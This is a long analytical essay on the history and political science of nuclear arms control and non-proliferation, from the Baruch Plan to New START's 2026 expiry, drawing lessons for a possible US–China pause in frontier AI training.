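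Changes of government make the pattern worse. George W. Bush's administration stopped the oil shipments promised under the Agreed Framework, which the Clinton administration had signed. Trump withdrew from the JCPOA, which Barack Obama's administration had negotiated. The Senate had not approved either agreement as a treaty, but it is unclear whether its approval would have saved them, because American presidents have also withdrawn from treaties.

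The best-known cases are a somewhat skewed sample, though, because they are known for having gone wrong. Prosser counts 31 states that had nuclear ambitions, of which more than 20 gave them up, and most of those that did have not since been invaded or had their governments overthrown. North Korea's safety also owes something to its artillery, which could devastate Seoul and protected the country before it had a bomb.

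### The case that limits hold while both sides deliver

The four bargains look different when set out by who stopped first.

| | How long the nuclear limits held | What the other side did | Who stopped first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | No return to nuclear weapons | Paid in full; Russia broke its promise on borders in 2014 | Russia |
| Libya | No return under Gaddafi | Lifted sanctions by 2006; joined the war against him in 2011 | No written promise to break |
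| North Korea | Plutonium: 1994 to 2002 | Sent oil, often late; never finished the reactors | Disputed |
| Iran | January 2016 to July 2019 | Lifted sanctions until May 2018 | The United States |

The agreements can be read as exchanges that failed when one side stopped delivering its part. Iran is the clearest case. It kept to the limits while it received sanctions relief and for about a year after the relief stopped, then abandoned them in steps. A government that had signed only to gain time would more likely have cheated earlier or abandoned the limits at once. In North Korea, too, the monitored freeze ended only after the oil deliveries stopped.

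Limits that inspectors can check tend to hold while both sides keep delivering what they promised. This finding is tentative because it rests on only two cases, one of them mixed. In Iran's case, one side stopped more than a year before the other, so the finding amounts to more than saying that agreements last until they end. North Korea is the reason the finding covers only limits that inspectors can check. Oil deliveries kept it honest about the plutonium that inspectors could see, but it began buying centrifuge technology while the oil was still arriving.

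The two readings are about different kinds of promise. Ukraine and Libya gave up everything early, and afterwards they most needed restraint from governments that had little left to lose by breaking their promises. North Korea and Iran kept their plants and could respond to a breach by restarting them. This gave the other side a continuing reason to keep its promises, but it also let North Korea build a bomb and brought Iran within reach of one. None of the arrangements in these four cases removed the risk of broken promises for both sides; irreversible disarmament put it on the state that disarmed, while a reversible freeze left more of it with that state's rivals.

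A pause in frontier training runs would be more like the freeze at Yongbyon than the removal of warheads from Ukraine. Developers would keep their chips, staff and existing models, so neither the United States nor China would have to rely on the other's goodwill alone for its safety. Each could resume if the other did, but this also makes breakout easier. North Korea took almost four years to go from expelling the inspectors to testing a bomb, and the JCPOA's limits were meant to ensure that breakout would take Iran a year. A developer with idle chips and a trained staff could restart within days, so a rival would have only the length of the training run to notice and respond.

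## Arms control between rivals of comparable power

Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran bargained with much stronger states, which could pay them, punish them or offer them protection. The United States and the Soviet Union faced no stronger state during the Cold War. Each was the other's main threat, so only the other could reassure it. Their attempts at restraint are therefore a closer precedent for the United States and China than the disarmament of a weaker state under pressure. The superpowers could not agree to give up the atomic bomb, but they limited missile defences for thirty years and scrapped a whole class of missiles. They also joined a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

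### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told a new UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and Baruch was offering to give them up.

The idea came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that March. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants thought inspections would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to own all uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb, leaving governments with safer activities such as power stations. The authority would spread its plants over many countries. If the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil,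 none would be far ahead.

Baruch kept the authority but returned most mining and refining to private companies, and he added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of each country's atomic resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
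| End of the American bombs | The last stage, with no date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Control | An international authority manages dangerous work and inspects the rest | Two UN committees exchange information and watch compliance |
| Punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

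Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required it to give up both at the start, after which Washington could decide whether to go on. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could continue making bombs through most of the process. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the Americans instead. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, and the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for such work.

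Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would locate targets for American bombers. They had some reason to. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack while the United States had the only atomic bombs, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Truman's government never tried this. The public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response.

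The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had so many causes of failure that removing one or two would not have saved it. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima and firmly opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and they worried little about an arms race because they expected to have the only bomb for years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch made things worse by fighting hard over the veto, which mattered little in practice because the only real sanction against a great power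 was war. But Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably have failed too, and that a deal would have needed very different circumstances, such as fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, or rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces. They admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty. The Soviet Union had a more specific objection to the American plan, which would have exposed it well before the United States disarmed. This suggests that the order of steps in an agreement can matter as much as the final terms, although probably no order would have satisfied Stalin in 1946.

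Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against reading too much into one case, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its power, whereas nobody has identified a level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Private companies, rather than governments, lead AI development. Negotiators in 1946 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, and AI has not caused a comparable disaster.

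### Why openness can be dangerous

Soviet fear of inspectors is an example of a general problem, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) model formally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Rivals would usually save money by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would produce anyway. Most scholars think they fail to agree because each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it refuses because inspectors would also learn other things, such as how to attack a base they are checking for banned missiles.

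An agreement must therefore let the inspecting state see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how much openness an agreement may need. Suppose a secret programme costs a state 0.5 and has a 20% chance of quickly producing a weapon worth 10. Cheating gains the state 0.2 × 10 − 0.5, or 1.5 on average. The agreement is worth 4 to it, and it loses this if its rival catches it or the finished weapon appears. If p is the chance of being caught before the weapon is ready, the expected loss is

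4 × (0.2 + 0.8p)

Cheating stops being worthwhile when p reaches about 22%. If the weapon is worth 20 instead of 10, p has to reach about 84%. The state may be able to tolerate the few inspections needed to reach 22% but not the many needed to reach 84%.

Governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive would therefore need to monitor a pause very closely. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except whether each side was complying, even for a weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could counter only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower side would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend mainly on what else inspectors would learn.

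The two political scientists test their argument on the period between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have kept track of this. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its military supplies were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

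Iraq's conduct after the 1991 Gulf War also fits this pattern. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

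Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust the inspector. In 1946 a Soviet physicist advising his country's UN delegation predicted that any international atomic authority would in reality be American.

### Races founded on error

Secrecy can also lead a state to race against a rival that is not racing. In *Are you really in a race?*, the researcher Haydn Belfield uses the physicist Leo Szilárd and the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg as examples of well-meaning people who helped start such races.

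In August 1939 Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb later brought many scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt anything comparable, but the Allies did not establish this until late 1944. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

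The Manhattan Project is evidence that removing the fear behind a programme may not stop it. The fear of a German bomb had gone more than six months before the first American test, but the project did not slow down. By then the government had spent most of the project's roughly $2 billion cost, was still fighting Japan, and had begun to think about the Soviet Union.

The other mistake was the belief in a "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American experts believed it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, later recalled that his colleagues thought they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). But Soviet leaders had decided against a large build-up in 1958. By Ellsberg's account, American intelligence concluded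 in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, about a tenth of the American number. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union then built rapidly, and by 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

Belfield regards both the race to build an atomic bomb before Germany and the race to close the missile gap as mistakes that hastened dangerous weapons. His case is stronger for the missile gap, because a German victory with atomic bombs would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one could have justified the Manhattan Project, given what its founders knew in 1939. Governments also underestimate their rivals. One American war plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite, assumed that the United States would have the only atomic bombs until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

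The Soviet Union could have ended the missile scare by opening its bases to visitors, but they would have seen how few missiles it had for retaliation. Nikita Khrushchev instead boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Like Britain in the 1930s, the Soviet Union had reason to hide its weakness, and its secrecy increased the fear that led the United States to arm. A country behind in AI might also keep inspectors out to hide its weakness.

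### The 1972 limits on missile defence

Satellites eased this problem because they could photograph missile bases without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, after a similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against such missiles. Each country could protect two areas, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one area each.

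Missile defence can frighten a rival because a state that strikes first has to shoot down only the few missiles the rival has left. The rival would have to build many more missiles to be sure that some got through. By leaving themselves open to retaliation, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a possible route to victory and removed one reason to add missiles. Fear was only one motive, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that Nixon's administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time.

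The ABM Treaty had no inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. This worked because a national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American intelligence discovered one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The United States made removing it a condition of further arms treaties. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and pulled down the radar, which had never operated. The United States had several years to respond, so it could use diplomacy instead of a crash programme.

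The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. It ended because George W. Bush's administration wanted a defence against states outside the treaty, such as North Korea. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the following June.

The freeze on launchers was less successful. Satellite images showed silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so the negotiators limited launchers, and both countries fitted more warheads to the missiles they had. Counting the chips in a data centre could mislead inspectors in the same way.

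### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the Moscow summit, banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nixon had already renounced these weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought them slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Cheap germ weapons would also have been most useful to countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal. The convention took effect in 1975. Satellites could not check compliance, and the convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

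The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as civilian pharmaceutical research, and the wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

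Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after defecting that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. The American restraint was real, but they had no way to see it. Their careers and budgets also depended on doubting it, so inspections might not have changed their minds. Still, this is the closest thing in this history to a test of one rival stopping first, and it did not reassure the other.

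Coe and Vaynman's model implies that rivals should not have agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and states can hide a laboratory in any city, so satellites could not verify compliance and adequate inspections would have been extremely intrusive. The rivals probably agreed because the American government thought it had little to lose. It had already given up the weapons, and Soviet cheating would not have removed its ability to retaliate. This is Jervis's point about states that could survive a rival's cheating, and this explanation offers little hope for AI if governments believe that one successful breakout would be decisive.

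The trade-off reappeared when governments tried to add inspections. After more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft in July 2001. American officials said the inspections would be too weak to catch a determined cheat but would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and had far more intrusive inspections than the 1972 agreements. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in western Europe. This revived the doubt that de Gaulle had raised with Eisenhower about American protection. In response, the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983. These could hit targets in the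 western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, leaving Soviet leaders very little time to decide whether a warning was real.

By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Moscow accepted the unequal numbers partly because the American missiles could reach Soviet territory, while its own missiles of this type could not reach the United States.

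Satellites could not reliably track the missiles because they were small and moved on trucks. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union refused because it feared that the Americans would learn the weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial processes.

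In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans looked for inspections that would reveal less. Inspectors could count missiles at declared bases, watch their destruction and live outside one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, they could use a sensor to check whether an outgoing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted missile also made there. The Americans knew that these inspections would miss some violations but judged them good enough. Soviet political leaders decided that the military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country.

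The INF Treaty is Coe and Vaynman's best evidence that clever inspection methods can allow an agreement that would otherwise be impossible. But much else changed between the two rounds. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting better relations with the West and to spend less on the military. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Ronald Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed over American plans for missile defence, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. Four months later, Gorbachev agreed to settle the issue of INF missiles separately. Even without the sensor, he might have accepted inspections that his predecessors would have considered too risky. Vaynman gives more weight to such changes in a 2026 book. She argues that new leaders and domestic unrest create uncertainty, and that states which expect deception may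 then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, but its missile ban was permanent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. Donald Trump's administration withdrew in August 2019, also citing China, which had never joined and had built many missiles in the banned range.

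Writers at the American think tank NIPP (2026) complain that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five-year gap between the accusation and the withdrawal supports their complaint, although the Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample. Detecting a breach is of limited use unless the government is prepared to act on it, and the less time it has to act, the more it needs to have decided in advance.

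### American, Russian and Chinese limits in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia offered to observe the warhead limits for another year if the United States did too, but says it received no answer.

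It is unclear whether an informal agreement replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two countries had no unwritten understandings and were not negotiating new limits. The handshake deal, if it existed, would have expired by August.

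On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated the statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their declaration, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported Putin's view that it had no ambitious goals.

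Each government's conditions for a new treaty depend on other countries. The United States wants China included, and Russia wants British and French weapons taken into account. China has long said that the two larger powers must first make deep cuts. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. According to Trump, the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. Xi left the usual demand for deep cuts out of his published remarks in Shenzhen, which may mean China's position is softening, though nobody has announced a change.

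Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China does not want an agreement that would freeze a large disadvantage. The superpowers limited long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. If China were behind in AI and refused limits for the same reason, the United States could wait for it to catch up or offer it compensation, such as access to the technology. If the United States waited, both countries would keep building more capable models until they were level. Sharing the technology would reduce the lead that advocates of racing count on for safety.

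## Statistical studies and survey experiments on why states give up nuclear programmes

Case histories can show how one government stopped its weapons programme, but the famous cases may be unusual. Political scientists have therefore compiled records of most countries since 1945 to find out whether fear, protection and pressure matter in general, comparing years when governments started or stopped weapons programmes with years when they did not. Others have asked officials and members of the public how they would react if an ally became more or less reliable. The results suggest that an ally's protection helps somewhat, but they are weaker than they look because so few countries have tried to build a bomb.

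### How the cross-national studies work

Each row in these datasets describes one country in one year. The row for South Korea in 1972 might record its income, its disputes with other countries, whether it had a nuclear-armed ally and whether it had a weapons programme. Researchers use the rows to estimate how each characteristic changes the chance that a country will start or stop a programme in a given year. Small yearly chances add up. A country with a 0.5% chance of starting a programme each year (an invented figure) has an 18% chance of starting one within 40 years. A security guarantee that halved the yearly chance would cut this to 9.5%.

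Researchers first have to decide when each programme began and ended. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, sorted countries into those with no interest in nuclear weapons, those exploring the idea, those pursuing a weapon and those that had one. The boundaries are often debatable, and moving one can change the apparent cause. Cuba's build-up in Angola, for example, can count as a cause of South Africa's programme only if the researcher chooses a late date for the decision to build a bomb. Taiwan's end date is just as hard to set, because it promised to stop several times and then resumed work.

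A dataset may have thousands of rows but only a few dozen programme starts, so a couple of coding decisions can reverse a result. Suppose protected countries start 4 programmes in 1,000 country-years (0.40%) and unprotected countries start 16 in 5,000 (0.32%). Protection then appears slightly harmful. If a researcher decides that two of the four protected countries that started programmes had guarantees too doubtful to count, the rates become roughly 0.20% and 0.36%, and protection appears to cut the risk by almost half.

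Selection is a deeper problem, because governments tend to give guarantees to countries in danger, which also have the most reason to want a bomb. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection in the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons, or 44%. Prosser counts 31 states in all with nuclear ambitions. If the two counts are compatible, that leaves about 19 among the 150 or so other countries, or 13%. Countries such as South Korea and West Germany had dangerous neighbours, which led them both to receive American protection and to take an interest in nuclear weapons, so the difference does not show that protection tripled that interest.

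Reverse causation is also possible. According to *Securing guarantees*, a doctoral dissertation, great powers may strengthen their commitments to an ally because it has acquired a bomb or might seek one. Ford promised to keep troops in South Korea after American officials had discovered the weapons programme there. If a statistical model included only the presence of a strong guarantee and an active programme in the same year, researchers could not use it to determine which had led to the other.

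### Mixed results on guarantees

Singh and Way studied about 150 countries between 1945 and 2000. Countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had the industry to make them and faced a long-standing rival or frequent military disputes, and less likely if they were well integrated into the world economy. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) looked separately at which states had weapons programmes and which had weapons. Security concerns helped to explain both. Members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme, but this may be partly because countries that do not want a bomb have the least reason to stay out of the treaty.

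These studies broadly agree that threatened countries are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, but they disagree about whether security guarantees stop them. According to Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, Singh and Way found mixed support for the idea that guarantees work, as did Jo and Gartzke, while a 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann found none. The strongest support comes from Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), which combined a statistical analysis with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concluded that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons.

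Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a guarantee. Most have relied on a list of formal defence pacts. Sukin points out that this list leaves out the American treaty with South Korea, on the technical ground that the Korean War never formally ended, but includes 1945 pacts between the United States and Latin American countries, even though those pacts had nothing to do with nuclear protection. Bleek and Lorber added the South Korean treaty and removed the Latin American pacts. South Korea started a weapons programme while it had a guarantee, so adding it should have made guarantees look less effective. Their result in favour of guarantees is therefore more persuasive than it would be with the standard list.

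A list of treaties also does not show changes in how much an ally believes them. South Korea's treaty did not change between 1969 and 1972, but in that time Nixon withdrew a US division from the country and Park began a weapons programme. Narang came closer to measuring what allies care about by comparing how precise and institutionalised their alliances with nuclear powers were. Allies with more precise and institutionalised arrangements spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This fits the view that specific commitments reassure allies more than vague ones, although a protector may also be more willing to make specific commitments to an ally it already trusts.

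Monteiro and Debs offer a reason why a guarantee might have no consistent effect, based on a formal model and historical cases rather than a regression. Their explanation combines the threat a state faces, its power relative to its enemies and the protection it gets from an ally. A serious threat gives a state a reason to want the bomb, but an enemy that notices the programme may attack before the state can finish. A weak state with no protector rarely gets that far because its enemy can attack without heavy losses. An ally's protection reduces the need for a bomb, but it also deters the enemy from attacking, which makes a bomb easier to build if the state still has an important fear that the ally's promise doesn't cover. A regression that estimates one average effect of alliances combines these two opposing effects.

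### Latent capability, rewards and threats

Most of this research is about why programmes start, but Mattiacci and Jones studied why they end. They used a multistate model, which treats having no programme, pursuing a weapon and possessing one as separate conditions and estimates the chance of moving between them in either direction. Latent capability made states more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to reverse course. Mattiacci and Jones explain that a state which could restart easily gives up less by stopping.

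This fits South Korea, where Park settled for the capacity to build a bomb later once he could no longer build one. It also suggests that a government might more readily agree to pause AI training if it could keep its chips and staff. But a reversal of this kind may not last, and a count of reversals does not show which ones did.

Mattiacci and Jones also found that the international non-proliferation regime (the NPT and the inspections and rules around it) discouraged states without programmes from starting them but made states that already had them less likely to stop. This may be a selection effect, because the regime would have deterred less determined governments, leaving only the most determined to start programmes.

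Researchers disagree more sharply about which outside pressures work. Rupal Mehta, in her 2020 book *Delaying Doomsday*, credits a combination of rewards and penalties backed by the threat of military force. Libya in 2003 looks like an example, though it is unclear which of the pressures and offers persuaded Gaddafi. Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, compared the effects of inducements and coercion on states seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012, and tried to separate the effects of policies a state faced at the same time. Offers of lasting cooperation did most to encourage states to scale back their programmes. Coercion sometimes worked but carried the greatest risk of speeding a programme up.

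Petrovics bases her explanation on the security motive. A sanction or a threat makes continuing a programme worse for the government, but it also makes the sender look dangerous, which is a reason to want a bomb. A nuclear energy agreement rewards the government for stopping and is also a sign that the sender means no harm. Her example of coercion backfiring is Iraq, which put more effort into its weapons programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

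Mehta and Petrovics could both be right, because threats might do harm alone but help when paired with a credible reward. But governments also choose their tools to suit the target. If they offer cooperation to states that already seem willing to stop and save threats for the stubborn ones, cooperation will look more effective than it is. Nicholas Miller similarly argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that states that depend heavily on the United States may never start a programme because they expect sanctions, so the states that end up under sanctions are mostly those that can bear them. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed therefore misses many cases where the threat of them worked.

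Petrovics also counts small steps away from a weapon as reversals. This is sensible for a study of what slows programmes, but a policy can then count as successful without ending any programme. The limits Iran accepted in 2015 would count as a success, although they lasted less than four years.

### Bell's test of the whole literature

By the mid-2010s, researchers had proposed dozens of causes of proliferation. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) used three methods to test 31 variables considered significant in earlier studies.

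- Extreme bounds analysis checks whether a result survives a change of company. A researcher normally reports a few regressions with a chosen set of control variables, and another reasonable set might make the result disappear. In extreme bounds analysis, the researcher runs the regression with a very large number of different sets. With 31 variables, for example, there are 4,060 ways to choose three controls from the other 30. A variable passes if its effect keeps the same direction and remains distinguishable from zero in nearly all of them.
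- Cross-validation checks whether a variable helps to predict cases that the model has not seen. The researcher hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest, predicts the hidden part, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. A variable that only happens to suit India and Pakistan will improve the fit when those countries are in the data but will be little help when they are hidden.
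- Random forests combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts country-years by a series of questions, such as whether the country has a rival and then whether it has much industry, using a random portion of the data. To see how much a variable matters, the researcher shuffles its values among the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become. Unlike an ordinary regression, a forest can discover by itself that rivalry matters only in countries with enough industry.

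Only a minority of the variables strongly explained which states had sought nuclear weapons, and even fewer improved predictions. Bell concluded that the statistical findings were more tentative than scholars typically understood.

A variable can be a real cause and still predict badly, especially when the event is rare. The invented dataset above has 20 starts in 6,000 country-years. If a model flagged 100 country-years as risky, including 10 of the 20 with starts, the flagged years would be about 30 times as dangerous as the average, but 90 of the 100 warnings would be false. A forecast that no country would ever start a programme would be right more than 99% of the time, but it would not help explain why countries build bombs.

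Bell's variables measure fear only roughly, for example by the number of disputes a country has been in, and a government may fear something that no dataset records. His results therefore do not show that fear is unimportant. But they are a reason not to rely on any single published estimate, including one that favours guarantees. If an estimated effect depends on which controls the researcher included, a policymaker cannot treat it as a forecast of what the next guarantee will do.

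Etel Solingen, who explains South Korea's restraint by its need for export growth, replied with a co-author in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*. They agreed that most quantitative studies explain and predict poorly, and disputed only the claim that scholars had failed to notice. In their view, experts generally understand the serious limits of both this work and qualitative research on the subject. Case histories therefore cannot simply make up for the weaknesses of the statistics.

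### A survey experiment in Britain

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly assign people to read about a strong or a weak guarantee. Any difference between the groups must then come from the guarantee or from chance. But participants are reacting to a paragraph rather than a real crisis, and most of them will never have to decide whether to build a bomb.

Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, thought the threat of American retaliation had to be only 5% credible to deter the Russians but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans. Sukin argues that the threat can also be too credible. A war over a European ally would do most of its damage in Europe, so the ally may be more cautious about escalation than the United States. Signs of American resolve could then make the ally fear that the United States will start a nuclear war on its behalf, and want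 its own weapons to have more say. In the 1950s British ministers worried about American impatience, and some saw a British hydrogen bomb as a way to restrain Washington.

In April and May 2021, Sukin asked 1,233 people in the United Kingdom to imagine that Russia had attacked a NATO country. She varied at random whether Russia used nuclear weapons, whether the American response would be nuclear or conventional, and whether British military officials thought that response very likely or very unlikely. A control group read nothing about the American response. She then asked whether people approved of more British investment in nuclear weapons. The table gives the share who approved. The 37% is an estimate from her regression results.

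| American response | Very unlikely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | About 37% | 30% |
| Nuclear | 33% | 36% |

Sukin concludes that credible nuclear guarantees backfire, because support for British nuclear weapons was higher when an American nuclear response was likely than when it was unlikely. The gap was only 3 percentage points, and with roughly 250 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 8 points. When the promise was of conventional help, support for nuclear weapons was about 7 points lower if the promise was reliable, as the usual theory of guarantees predicts, though this could also be chance. The difference between these two effects is the stronger result, but it is statistically significant only when Sukin adjusts for people's backgrounds and foreign policy views.

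Sukin's advice to reassure allies with conventional forces rather than nuclear threats therefore has better support than the claim that nuclear guarantees backfire. It is also consistent with Lanoszka's view that allies care most about troops. In her experiment, 54% of respondents thought the American alliance would draw Britain into a nuclear conflict it could otherwise have avoided, which is further evidence of the fear she describes. But Britain already has nuclear weapons, so the experiment measured support for improving an arsenal, not for acquiring one. Sukin found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment in South Korea, where the question was whether to acquire the bomb.

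### Asking officials and experts about abandonment

Blankenship (2025), in *Do Alliance Abandonment and Coercion Increase Support for Nuclear Weapons?*, surveyed 110 foreign policy specialists in 16 European members of NATO between November 2023 and March 2024. Half of them worked or had worked in government. They rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 to 5, first in general and then in a series of imagined situations.

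| Situation | Average support (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 |
| The country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The United States will not defend the country unless it spends more | 2.18 |
| The United States refuses to defend the country, or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Support for getting a bomb rose by about a quarter in the scenario where the United States abandoned the country outright, but that was less than half a point on a five-point scale, and most respondents were still opposed. Nearly half had named the American alliance as the most important reason their government was not seeking a bomb. The other common reasons were international norms and national identity. Most of the restraint therefore remained after its main reason was removed, at least in survey answers.

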